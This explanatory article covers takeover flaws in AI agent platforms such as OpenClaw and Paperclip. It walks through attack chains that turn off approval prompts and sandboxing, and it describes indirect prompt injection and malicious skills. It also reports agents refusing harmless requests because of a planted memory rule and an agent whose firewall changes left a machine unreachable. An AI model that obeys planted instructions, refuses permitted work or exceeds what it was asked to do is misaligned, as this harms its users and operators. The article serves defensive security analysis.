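# How AI agent platforms can be taken over, and how such findings are used to judge them

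## What an agent platform is and what taking it over means

An AI agent platform is software that lets a language model act through tools such as a command shell, a file system, a web browser and online accounts. A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text. The platform sends the model a request and a description of the available tools, then reads the reply. If the reply specifies a tool to use, the platform runs that tool and gives the model the result. People use these platforms to fill in forms, process documents, write software and manage servers.

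This arrangement changes the damage a security flaw can do. In ordinary software, the code determines what the program does, and an attacker who cannot change the code has to look for mistakes in how it handles input. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) points out that in an agent platform the model's output is a control signal, so text from the model can start a shell command. Anyone who can influence what the model reads therefore has some control over what the computer does. Agent platforms also still have the older kinds of programming mistakes.

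### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent platform that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions mostly through chat apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, and in the last week of that month Steinberger renamed it twice, first to Moltbot, after trademark complaints from Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), and then to OpenClaw. It spread very fast. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has more than 330,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The main published analyses of OpenClaw's architecture date from the spring, before the foundation released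 version 2.0 on August 30, 2026, so some details may have changed.

### One request, from chat message to command

Suppose a user away from home asks the agent over Telegram to find last month's invoices on their home computer and rename them by date.

The message enters OpenClaw through a channel, which is the adapter for one messaging service. OpenClaw has about fifteen channels, including ones for Telegram, Slack, Discord and WhatsApp. The Telegram channel checks the sender against a list of people who may give the agent orders, identifies which conversation the message belongs to, and puts it in the gateway's queue.

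The gateway is OpenClaw's central service, which authenticates connections and routes requests to the parts that carry them out. One gateway runs on each host and holds all the messaging connections, according to the project's documentation page *Gateway architecture*. By default it listens on loopback, the address a computer uses to reach itself. The desktop app, command line and web interface all connect to it, as do nodes, the devices on which the agent can act. A new device needs approval, and the gateway then issues it a token, a secret string that identifies it on later connections. For convenience, the gateway can automatically approve a device connecting from the same machine, though its own password or token check still applies. A browser on the user's computer also connects from the same machine, whatever page it has open, so loopback is less safe than developers often assume.

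The message goes from the queue to the agent runtime, which runs the loop between the model and its tools. The runtime builds a prompt from several parts, of which the user's message is often the shortest.

Another is the skill, a plug-in made of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Wang and colleagues describe three layers: a description that the agent uses to find the right skill, the instructions themselves, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. A skill for the invoice job might explain how to read dates out of PDF files. OpenClaw gives the text of a loaded skill the same trust as instructions from the operator, the person who runs the installation.

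Memory holds the recent conversation and longer-term information the agent has stored about the user, such as which folder the invoices are usually in. Because the runtime feeds memory back into later prompts, a false entry can keep influencing the agent long after the conversation that produced it.

The runtime sends the finished prompt to a model, usually over the internet to a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though users can also run a model locally. The model will probably reply to the invoice request with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In this case, the call would contain a command to list a folder's contents. The runtime intercepts the call. It handles some calls itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, and forwards commands meant for the host through the gateway to local execution, a privileged process on the user's machine.

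To run a command locally, OpenClaw compares its text with a list of permitted commands, checks whether the user has approved it, and then runs it. OpenClaw can also run tool calls inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a program from the rest of the machine. Without a sandbox, the command runs directly in the host's shell, where it has full access to files and processes, according to Suwansathit and colleagues. In version 2.0, users still have to switch the sandbox on. After the command runs, OpenClaw sends the list of files back to the model, which issues the next command. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer, which the Telegram channel delivers.

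None of the checks along this path compares the command with what the user asked for. The channel checks the sender, the gateway checks a token, and local execution checks the wording of a command. Suwansathit and colleagues see OpenClaw's main weakness in this division of checks among layers, each of which enforces its own rule and assumes that its input comes from someone the operator trusts. An attacker who gets past one layer can therefore appear legitimate to the next.

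### Full takeover

Full takeover means that an attacker can run commands of their choice on the machine that hosts the platform, with the platform's own rights. Security notices more often use the term "remote code execution", which means running an attacker's commands on a machine over a network. Remote code execution is often also full takeover, but not if the commands run inside a working sandbox or under an account with fewer rights than the platform has.

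A data leak and the misuse of a single account are both less serious than a full takeover. In a leak, the attacker reads something they should not, such as a chat history or an API key (the secret a program uses to log in to an online service), but cannot make the machine do anything. An attacker who misuses one account, for example by tricking the agent into sending mail from the user's mailbox, does real harm, but only within what that mailbox can do, and the owner can cut off the agent's access to it. After a full takeover, the attacker can read every key the platform can read, change the agent's settings and memory, and install other software that stays when the owner deletes the platform.

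A leak can also lead to a takeover. If the leaked secret is the gateway's token, the attacker can sign in as the operator. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstruct an attack chain in which someone with a stolen token could rewrite the list of approved commands, and the host would then run any command the attacker had added. Anyone assessing a report of a leak therefore also needs to ask what the leaked secret gives access to.

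The damage from a takeover depends mostly on the permissions the agent already had. In many break-ins, the intruder starts with few rights and has to gain an administrator's. An agent that manages servers already has those rights because its job requires them. If an agent runs in a sealed container with no stored passwords, its owner may lose an afternoon to a takeover. The same flaw in an agent on a developer's laptop may expose the company's source code and cloud accounts. Restricting the agent's rights on the machine solves only part of the problem, because the attacker can also use the agent's logged-in accounts on other systems.

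An agent's permissions can lead to damage even without an attacker. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a user asked for a basic security check of a system. The agent inspected the system, then changed its firewall and restarted services. Each step was defensible, but together they left the machine unreachable. The agent could already perform all of these actions, so an attacker who took it over would start with the same abilities. This is a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

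### Three routes to takeover

An attacker can reach this position by a remote path into the software, by a malicious plug-in or by a hidden command.

A remote path is a flaw in the platform's own code that someone can exploit over a network. The code might skip a login check, or run input as a program. The attack need not involve the model. The mistake can be small. For example, OpenClaw's channel for Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, recognized authorized senders by their permanent account ID or their display name, and any user could change their display name to match an authorized person's. This let a stranger instruct the agent, though that alone is not a takeover. The developers fixed the flaw by removing the comparison with display names. Suwansathit and colleagues found the same mistake in the channels for Telegram, Discord, Google Chat and others, because each channel had its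 own code for checking senders. The remote path also includes attacks by insiders. Deng and colleagues use the term "malicious tenant" for someone with a legitimate account on a shared installation who breaks out of the space assigned to that account.

A patch closes flaws of this type, at least for operators who install it.

A malicious plug-in gets in when someone installs it, which in OpenClaw usually means installing a skill from ClawHub, the public registry. The attacker does not have to break anything, because the platform is built to load a skill's instructions and act on them. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw wrote skills from the registry straight into the agent's workspace without checking a signature, and that the model could not distinguish a stranger's instructions from the operator's. Developers can add signatures, and the registry can scan its skills and remove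 the malicious ones it finds. These measures help, but a signature only establishes who published a skill, and removing one malicious skill does not stop another from being installed. The weakness is in the design as long as the platform treats a skill's instructions as if they came from the operator.

A hidden command, which researchers call indirect prompt injection, is an instruction planted in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email, a document or a tool's output. The model follows it as if the user had given it. Deng and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw with a web page containing a hidden command, and the agent dropped the user's task and printed the text the page demanded. They also planted an invented rule in the agent's long-term memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. Neither test was a takeover, since printing a sentence does no harm,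 but the tests show that the model will follow instructions that didn't come from its user. Whether an attacker can use this to run a command on the host depends on which tools the agent can use.

Patches can close particular openings for hidden commands. OpenClaw's developers have dealt with cases in which the platform itself copied outside text, such as the descriptive data of a Slack channel, into the prompt. Patches cannot close every opening, because an agent that reads nothing from outside is of little use. The model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one body of text, and has no reliable way to keep the two apart. Conventional programs can treat a log entry or a file name as information by default, but Suwansathit and colleagues argue that this default fails in "a system where the context window is the program". The context window is everything the model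 is given when it produces a reply.

They also explain why one defense will not cover everything. They classify attacks by their position relative to the model's reasoning. An attack on the command filter works below it, a malicious skill works beside it, and a hidden command works above it. A better command filter stops attacks from below but does little against a hidden command, because the model has already produced an ordinary tool call, of a kind the filter permits, before the filter checks anything.

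In practice, a single attack can combine these routes. For example, a hidden command can get the agent to make a call that triggers a bug in the gateway. Patching the bug prevents the worst outcome, but the agent remains as easy to mislead as before.

### Advisories, CVEs and the CVSS score

When researchers find a flaw in a platform's code, the developers normally publish an advisory, a notice that describes one vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. OpenClaw had 470 advisories by mid-April 2026, according to Suwansathit and colleagues. Many flaws also get a CVE, a shared public identifier for the vulnerability. Advisories suit the remote path best, because a malicious skill has no fixed version that users could upgrade to.

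Advisories usually carry a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, FIRST, the US non-profit that owns the system, classes scores of 7.0 to 8.9 as High and 9.0 or more as Critical. Advisories normally give the base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case and leaves out the circumstances of any particular user.

The base score combines eight judgments. Four concern how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be (attack vector, AV), whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control (attack complexity, AC), what access the attacker needs beforehand (privileges required, PR), and whether another person must do something, such as open a link (user interaction, UI). Three concern the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The last is scope, which changes when the damage reaches something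 under a different security authority. FIRST uses that term for whatever controls access, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. A flaw that lets a program escape its sandbox is a typical case.

The analyst's choice on each point, apart from scope, stands for a number. A change of scope raises the number for privileges required, from 0.62 to 0.68 if the attacker needs low privileges and from 0.27 to 0.5 if the attacker needs high ones; the other numbers stay the same. Scope also selects which version of the formula applies:

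```
ISS            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If scope is unchanged:
  Impact     = 6.42 × ISS
  Base score = Roundup( min( Impact + Exploitability, 10 ) )

If scope is changed:
  Impact     = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15
  Base score = Roundup( min( 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10 ) )
```

ISS is the impact sub-score, and Roundup rounds up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero or less, the base score is 0.

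Take an attack over a network (0.85), of low complexity (0.77), that needs no privileges (0.85) and has high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability (0.56 each). This is roughly what a full takeover through a remote path looks like. ISS is 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.915, which makes the impact 5.87 with scope unchanged. If no user has to act (0.85), exploitability is 3.89. The sum is 9.76, and the score is 9.8. If a user has to act, 0.62 replaces 0.85, exploitability falls to 2.84, and the score is 8.8. With scope changed, both scores rise:

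| Must a user act? | Scope | Impact | Exploitability | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unchanged | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| No | Unchanged | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Yes | Changed | 6.05 | 2.84 | 9.6 | Critical |
| No | Changed | 6.05 | 3.89 | 10.0 | Critical |

As the top row shows, a flaw can be officially rated High even if it gives an attacker control of the whole machine once the victim opens one web page. Headlines will often call such a flaw critical, which fairly describes the outcome but misstates the rating. The third row differs from the top row only in scope, which analysts can disagree about for agent platforms. Because these platforms are meant to run commands on the host, one analyst may count the host as part of the platform and score the flaw 8.8, while another may count it as outside the platform, so that the attacker has crossed a boundary,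 and score the flaw 9.6.

CVSS also lets users adjust a score to their own installation. FIRST gives the example of a service that runs with reduced privileges, where the three impacts might each drop from High to Low. With scope unchanged and no user action, this lowers the 9.8 to 7.3. Few readers of an advisory make this adjustment, and even the adjusted score measures severity and "is not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards agency NIST.

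## OpenClaw: takeover from a web page

OpenClaw users can run the agent from a control page, a web interface that opens in a browser and connects to the gateway. In January 2026 this page had a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let a website take over the user's machine. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how the flaw was found. The company sells software that searches code for flaws, and its scanner flagged a suspicious path through three of OpenClaw's files. A researcher, whom CyberInsider names as Mav Levin, then combined this flaw with a second one and built a working attack.

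### The link that gave away the token

The control page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it. It saved the address without checking it, connected to it as soon as the page loaded, and sent the user's access token to log in. These steps make sense for someone whose gateway runs on another machine, but they also let anyone create a link containing their own server's address and receive the token of a user who clicked it.

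With the token, the attacker could sign in to an installation on the open internet, read the user's messages and stored API keys, and act in the user's name. In this simple form, the attack did not work on an OpenClaw installation running on the user's own computer. It also did not get past the sandbox or run commands of the attacker's choice, so it was not a full takeover.

### Why loopback did not help

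Most users run OpenClaw on their own computer and leave the gateway on loopback, so an attacker elsewhere cannot connect to it even with a valid token. Levin got around this by having the victim's browser make both connections the attack needs.

One connection goes from the control page to the attacker's server. Binding a service to loopback limits who can connect to it, not where a browser can connect. The advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives this as the reason loopback installations were exploitable. This connection carried the token out, but the attacker still had to use it.

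The other connection goes from the attacker's web page to the gateway on the victim's machine. Browsers normally restrict such connections through the same-origin policy, which limits how a page from one site can interact with another site or a local service. But the policy does not cover WebSockets, which the gateway uses to keep a connection open so that both ends can send messages at any time. A WebSocket server must therefore check the origin header, in which the browser names the site a page came from. depthfirst found that OpenClaw's gateway did not check it, so a script on the attacker's page could connect to the gateway from inside the victim's browser and log in with the stolen token.

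Two safeguards remained. By default, OpenClaw asked the user for approval before running a dangerous command, and some users had also switched on the sandbox. The gateway controls both settings, and the stolen token gave Levin's script permission to change them. The script turned off the approval prompts, set commands to run directly on the host instead of in the sandbox, and sent a command. The attack did not need a flaw in the sandbox itself, though researchers reported some in May 2026. It took milliseconds, and the victim did not have to type or approve anything after opening the page.

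These safeguards limit what a misled agent can do, but they cannot stop someone who has the operator's token, because the operator is allowed to turn them off.

### The fix in version 2026.1.29

OpenClaw's developers released the fix on January 30, 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026), and depthfirst published the details two days later. Since version 2026.1.29, the control page asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. This stops the token from leaking silently, but it does not limit what an attacker can do with a stolen one. Upgrading also does not cancel a token that has already leaked, so depthfirst told users who suspected a leak to replace their tokens.

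The flaw scores 8.8, which is High rather than Critical because the victim has to open a web page. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the entry in the central CVE list, includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, dated February 3. CISA rated the technical impact as total and put exploitation at the proof-of-concept stage, meaning attack code was public but CISA had no evidence of real attacks. The entry also links to a report by the security company Ethiack, and depthfirst mentions another person who had reported the same bug, which suggests that an attacker could have found it too.

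### A tool call that could send the token out

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University describe a flaw similar to the one in the control page, but on the server side, where no browser is involved. Some of the agent's tools connect to the gateway, and a tool call could include the address to use. OpenClaw didn't check this address, so a call with an attacker's address made it connect to the attacker's server. Because OpenClaw sends its token while setting up a connection, the attempt alone gave the token away.

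With the stolen token, the attacker can take over the host by rewriting the list of approved commands. The gateway treated permission to run commands as permission to change the rules for running them, so it forwarded such changes as ordinary requests.

Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed this chain from the code changes that fixed it. They present it as three advisories, each rated Moderate or High, describing flaws that together allow unauthenticated remote code execution. The chain fits their general point about layers that rely on one another's checks, but the official records only partly support the details.

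The code change they quote for the first step belongs to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026), although their reference list gives the advisory for Levin's flaw. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, has the developers' account as *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), with a severity score of 7.6 (High). The developers describe how an attacker could make the host try to connect to other addresses, including private ones, and sometimes learn which ones respond. They do not mention a leaked token, though the score is based on a high loss of confidentiality.

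Suwansathit and colleagues cite CVE-2026-28466 for the last step. It is rated Critical in GitHub's database, according to GCVE's *GHSA-GV46-4XFQ-JV58* (2026), and OSV's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026) lists a score of 9.4 under CVSS 4.0, the newer version of the scoring system. In CVE-2026-28466, the gateway forwarded a caller's request to the host without removing internal fields that mark a command as approved, so a signed-in client could approve its own commands. The flaw they explain is a different one, but an attacker with a stolen token could have used either to run commands.

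So not every advisory they cite was below Critical. CVE-2026-28466 scores 9.9 under CVSS 3.1 because the analyst treated the host as a separate security authority, which changes the scope. With scope unchanged, as in the score for CVE-2026-25253, the same flaw would score 8.8, which is High. Exploiting CVE-2026-28466 requires a login, which the leaked token supplies. Someone who assessed the two flaws separately could reasonably have treated the login requirement as protection.

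The attack is "unauthenticated" only in that the attacker doesn't have to sign in at the start. Something still has to make the tool call. The developers say that in typical setups only signed-in operators and trusted automation can do this, and that an arbitrary internet user cannot trigger the flaw. But an agent that follows a hidden command could make the call for a stranger, and the chain that Suwansathit and colleagues describe does begin with a tool call from the model. The attacker would then still need to reach the gateway. If the gateway listens only on loopback, the stolen token is useless from outside unless the victim's browser carries the connection, as it did in Levin's attack.

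Version 2026.2.14 fixed both flaws that have official records. Tool calls can now name only a loopback address on the gateway's own port or the remote address the operator configured. The gateway also removes approval fields from incoming requests and restores them only when they match a real approval for the same device. A separate change stopped the gateway from forwarding requests that alter the list of approved commands.

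### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a web page

The January confirmation prompt did not stop web pages from connecting directly to the local gateway. On February 26, 2026, Oasis Security published a second attack of this kind, which needs no leaked token. The company named it ClawJacked (The Hacker News, 2026), and the flaw is listed as *CVE-2026-32025* (GitLab, 2026).

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes a scenario in which a developer runs OpenClaw on a laptop, with a password-protected gateway on loopback. The developer opens a malicious website, or a legitimate one that an attacker has compromised. A script on the page connects to the gateway over WebSocket, guesses the password, and registers itself as a trusted device.

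OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), which reproduces the developers' advisory, lists three checks that should have prevented this but were missing or did not apply to local connections. The gateway did not enforce the origin check for some types of client other than its own control page. It did not limit password guesses that came from loopback. It could also approve a new device on the same machine without asking the user, even when the "device" was a script in a browser.

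These exemptions were meant for OpenClaw's own command line and desktop app, local tools that users would not want to be locked out of or have to approve repeatedly.

The missing limit on guesses mattered most. The gateway neither counted nor logged failed attempts from loopback, and Oasis Security sustained hundreds of guesses a second from a browser. At that rate, a script can try a short list of common passwords in under a second and a large dictionary in minutes, so it would quickly find a password that appears in a dictionary or a list of leaked passwords. A random password would be much harder to find. Trying every combination of eight lowercase letters at 500 guesses a second would take about 13 years, and the page would have to stay open the whole time. Oasis's conclusion that "a human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance" is therefore too strong. Installations that used a long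 random token instead of a password were not open to this attack.

A correct guess gave the attacker an administrator's session. The script could then give the agent orders, read the gateway's configuration and logs, and list every paired device. Oasis demonstrated the attack from an unrelated website as far as exchanging messages with the agent, and the user saw no sign of it. Oasis says the attacker could go on to run shell commands on paired devices. That would take little more, since Levin had already shown what a script can do with administrator's rights on the gateway.

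The developers shipped a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. It extends the origin check to other clients that connect directly from a browser, so the gateway can reject a script from an unknown site before it makes any guesses. Failed logins from a browser now count toward a limit even if they come from loopback. The gateway also no longer silently approves browser clients other than the control page. All three changes concern browser connections, so local tools remain as convenient as before, but the gateway no longer treats everything on loopback as safe.

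How serious ClawJacked was depends on how much weight one gives to the attacker's need to guess the password. Oasis reports that the OpenClaw team classed it as High, whereas GitHub's database lists it as Moderate. The OSV entry contains both a 7.5 under CVSS 3.1, which is High, and a 5.7 under CVSS 4.0, which is Medium. The 7.5 is lower than the 8.8 for Levin's flaw only because having to guess the password raises the attack complexity. The 5.7 is also based on rating the attack as local and on assuming no loss of confidentiality on the vulnerable system. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the attacker's ability to read the system's configuration and logs. The developers call the flaw "serious, but conditional", which seems fair, though a user with a weak password only had to visit a malicious website to be exposed.

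### Counts of reachable installations

Some users put the gateway directly on the internet instead of keeping it on loopback, although OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for access from another machine. Several companies have counted these exposed installations, and their counts range from about 21,000 to half a million.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "exposed", which can mean reachable, unauthenticated or vulnerable. A reachable installation answers a connection from a stranger. An unauthenticated one also lets the stranger in without a password or token. A vulnerable one has a known flaw, because of its version or settings. An installation can be reachable without being unauthenticated or vulnerable.

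Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 installations on January 31, 2026. According to its *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys searched for control pages whose titles contained the project's earlier names, Moltbot and Clawdbot, so it would have missed pages that already used the new name. The search could not determine whether strangers could log in, but eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reports that most of these installations still required a token. Version 2026.1.29 was one day old, so many of the installations were probably vulnerable to Levin's attack, but Censys' search did not test for that.

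Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports that the security company Bitsight saw more than 30,000 installations between January 27 and February 8. A total over several days includes machines that were online only briefly, so it can exceed a one-day count even if the number online at any moment has not grown.

Both the 40,000 and the 135,000 figures come from SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, with the number still rising. Counting addresses instead of installations would have lowered the 40,214 figure by more than a quarter. The higher figure appears in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

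SecurityScorecard also called 63% of the installations it observed vulnerable, which would be about 25,000 of the 40,214. But it linked only 1,493 to known vulnerabilities and 549 to earlier break-ins, so the 63% must be based on a broader test than the 1,493, perhaps the version number alone. None of these figures is the number of installations that anyone could enter without a login.

Longform.social attributes a count of 63,070 at the end of March to Censys, which identified the software by how it responded to requests. The site calls this a fall of roughly 53% from SecurityScorecard's 135,000, but the two companies used different methods, so the comparison is poor evidence of a decline. Censys's own count had nearly tripled since January, though Censys had also changed its method.

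Censys data also produced a count about eight times the 63,070 in the same month. At the RSAC security conference, Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks showed a journalist a live search that returned almost 500,000 results, up from 230,000 a week earlier, according to Claw Times. The number of installations is unlikely to have risen and fallen that much within days. A looser search that matched other things, or counted the same installation several times, would better explain the gap.

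A public website called the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard goes further than the scans by listing the login status and known flaws of each entry. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* gives its total as 250,586, while fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* gives 605,904 for another copy of the site. Both totals count reachable installations, so anyone who wants only the unauthenticated ones has to filter the list. A figure of 245,000 also circulates. Its origin has not been established, though it is close to the watchboard's lower total and to Maor's 230,000, so it deserves less weight than a count with a known date and method.

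| Count | Source | Date in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | Censys | January 31 | Page titles with the two earlier names |
| More than 30,000 | Bitsight, in Cruz | January 27 to February 8 | All installations seen in the period |
| 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | February | Running count, at 28,663 addresses |
| More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, in a later press report | February | Later reading of the running count |
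| 63,070 | Censys, in longform.social | March 31 | Responses that identify the software |
| Almost 500,000 | Maor, in Claw Times | March | Live search of Censys data |
| 250,586 | Watchboard, in AI Insight Log | Not stated | Public list with login status |
| 605,904 | Watchboard, in fanweixiao | Not stated | Another copy of the list |

The dated scans indicate that tens of thousands of OpenClaw gateways were reachable from the internet in early 2026. It is much less certain how many of them gave strangers access. The number of vulnerable gateways also depends on how quickly people upgrade. Claw Times points out that OpenClaw has no central way to patch a group of installations, so administrators have to update each one separately.

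All of these counts leave out the installations that most concerned Levin and Oasis Security. An internet scan cannot detect a gateway bound to loopback, but a web page in its owner's browser could reach it. A company that scans its network from outside and finds nothing may still have dozens of laptops running a version from January. A gateway that does appear in scans can resist both attacks if it runs a current version and requires a long random token.

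## Paperclip: a new account that becomes an administrator

Paperclip is a control plane, the part of an agent platform that creates, configures and starts agents and holds their credentials. One installation can manage agents for many users, whereas OpenClaw usually runs one person's agent. Paperclip's developers describe it as a platform for operating "zero-human companies". On August 4, 2026, Oasis Security, which had also found ClawJacked, published research on three flaws in Paperclip, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*. Two of them allowed a full takeover. Oasis sells software for managing what AI agents can access, so it benefits from alarming findings, but public advisories support most of the technical details.

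### Settings that contain commands

Paperclip groups agents into companies. A user of one company should not be able to reach another company's agents, tasks or settings. Each agent has an adapter, which connects it to the place where it works. On the Paperclip server, the process adapter runs the command specified in the agent's settings.

Sagi Layani stresses in *Breaking the Paperclip*, Oasis's technical report, that the process adapter is a legitimate feature, not a vulnerability. But anyone who can add and start an agent with this adapter can run any command with the server's rights. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that the authorization checks in front of the adapter are therefore "the only thing between an outsider and arbitrary code execution".

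Those checks depend on Paperclip's mode. In authenticated mode, users sign in, and only an instance administrator has rights over the whole installation. Local mode, the default for developers who run Paperclip on their own computer, has no sign-in.

### From sign-up to a command on the server

CVE-2026-41679, which has a severity score of 10.0, affected Paperclip's authenticated mode with its default settings. An attacker only had to reach the server over a network and send it six requests.

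The first two created an account and signed in. Paperclip let anyone register, without an invitation or a check of their email address.

The next two obtained a lasting API key. To connect to a user's account, a command-line program requests access, a signed-in user approves the request, and Paperclip activates a key. Anyone could request access, and a signed-in user could approve their own request. Many command-line tools work this way, which is reasonable if the operator has vetted everyone who has an account. With open registration, however, a stranger could issue themselves a key.

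The fifth request imported a company. Only an instance administrator could create a company directly in Paperclip, but any user with what Paperclip calls board access could create one by importing it, and the new key provided that access. The import route had the weaker check even though it allowed more, since an imported company can include agents already configured with the commands they will run.

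The last request started the imported agent. Here Paperclip checked whether the user had access to the company, and the attacker did, having just imported it. The process adapter then ran the attacker's command on the server. Layani's script completed the whole sequence in under 30 seconds.

The attacker's account could do one thing reserved for instance administrators, though it never became an administrator itself. Combined with the process adapter, that was enough to take over the instance.

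### What the developers fixed and what they left open

Layani has given two explanations of the underlying cause. According to the original advisory of April 10, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-68QG-G8MG-6PR7* (2026), the cause was open registration combined with self-approval, and the import route was only the way to run a command at the time. The August report instead gives the root cause as the unequal checks on the two routes.

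The developers' fix matches the August explanation. Only an instance administrator can now import a new company, and importing into an existing company requires access to it. Registration can still be open, although the April advisory had asked the developers to close it by default, verify email addresses and stop users from approving their own requests. A setting to turn registration off already existed, but the deployment guide didn't mention it.

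The April advisory also warned that a stranger with a key could wait for the next missing check. Another missing check became public six days later. GitLab's *GHSA-47wq-cj9q-wpmp* (2026) describes how any signed-in user, even one who had just registered and belonged to no company, could create an access token for any agent in any company. On the same day, the developers disclosed a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 that involved a cleanup command in a workspace's settings, according to a notice from Aix-Marseille Université (2026).

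These cases support the April explanation, because open registration lets a stranger exploit any missing check. But a ban on self-approval might not have stopped the original attack by itself. The code quoted in the advisory already seems to treat a signed-in user as having board access. If so, the key mainly made that access last. Either way, the import route needed its own fix.

### Routes without an access check

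The second of the three flaws, GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j, scores 8.3. Several of Paperclip's routes answered requests from people who had not signed in. One returned the tasks linked to an agent's run to anyone who knew the run's identifier. Others revealed the instructions written for agents, or the software's version and mode, which would help an attacker plan.

Paperclip let requests from unknown senders through and relied on each route to reject them. If a developer forgot the check on one route, that route was open. Layani recommends that the server refuse such requests by default, except on a short list of public routes.

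In a blog post with the same title as the technical report, Layani (2026) lists this flaw as one of "three routes to the same outcome", which is running commands. The report supports only the exposure of data and workflows. GitLab's *GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j* (2026) adds that some routes let a stranger change things, but it does not describe a takeover either.

### DNS rebinding: how a web page became the local administrator

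The third flaw, which scores 9.6, affected local mode, where Paperclip listened on loopback and gave every request the rights of an instance administrator. OpenClaw also trusted local connections too much, but it required a token or password, while Paperclip required no credentials. The attacker only had to send Paperclip a request through the developer's browser.

The attack used DNS rebinding. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a hostname, such as example.com, into the numeric address that a browser connects to. A domain's owner sets that address and can set it to 127.0.0.1, the loopback address. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* describes the technique as a way around the browser's same-origin policy, which compares hostnames and ports but not numeric addresses.

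Against Paperclip, it worked as follows:

1. A developer with Paperclip running opens the attacker's page. The page's hostname has two addresses, the attacker's server and loopback. The browser connects to the attacker's server and loads a script. The page uses the same port as Paperclip, because the browser would treat a different port as a different site.
2. The attacker's server stops answering. When the script sends another request to the same hostname, the browser tries the second address and reaches Paperclip on the developer's own machine.
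3. The hostname and port are still the same, so the browser treats Paperclip as part of the attacker's site. It lets the script send requests and read the replies.
4. Paperclip receives the requests over loopback and gives them administrator's rights. The script needs no cookie, password or key.
5. The script imports a company containing an agent with the process adapter and starts the agent. The command runs with the developer's rights.

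The developer does nothing except open the page.

Paperclip could have detected the attack from the Host header, the part of a web request that contains the hostname the browser is contacting. Rebinding changes only the numeric address behind the name, so the header still contained the attacker's hostname, and a script on a page cannot alter this header. Paperclip now checks it in local mode and rejects hostnames it does not recognize. The script could pass this check by sending its request to "localhost" instead, but the browser would treat that as a different site and apply the same-origin policy.

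The hostname check only protects against web pages, because another program on the same machine can put any name in the header. Calderone advises teams to check hostnames and also require a login in local mode.

The developers also restricted imports. Paperclip now checks the adapter type, blocks the process adapter in imports meant to be safe for agents to perform, and can hold new agents for approval. A later release added separate signing keys for each company and more ways to sandbox agents, including one that operators can host themselves.

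This attack and Levin's attack on OpenClaw both let a web page take over a developer's machine. The first scores 9.6 and the second 8.8 only because their scope ratings differ, so the gap is weak evidence of which is worse.

### Fixed versions

| Flaw | Score | What the attacker needed | Result | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-41679 | 10.0 | Network access to a server in authenticated mode | Full takeover | 2026.416.0 |
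| GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j | 8.3 | Network access to a server in authenticated mode | Exposed data and workflows | 2026.416.0 |
| GHSA-x8hx-rhr2-9rf7 | 9.6 | A developer in local mode who opened a web page | Full takeover | 0.3.1 |

These are the versions in Layani's report, but other sources disagree on two of them. For the first flaw, GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) gives 2026.410.0, while the release notes for Paperclip's *v2026.414.0* list the fix there. Paperclip's newer version numbers contain the release date, so if the fix came only in 2026.416.0, the complete attack instructions in the April 10 advisory may have been public for six days before operators could upgrade to a fixed version. A scanner that relies on GitLab's record could also pass a version that is still vulnerable.

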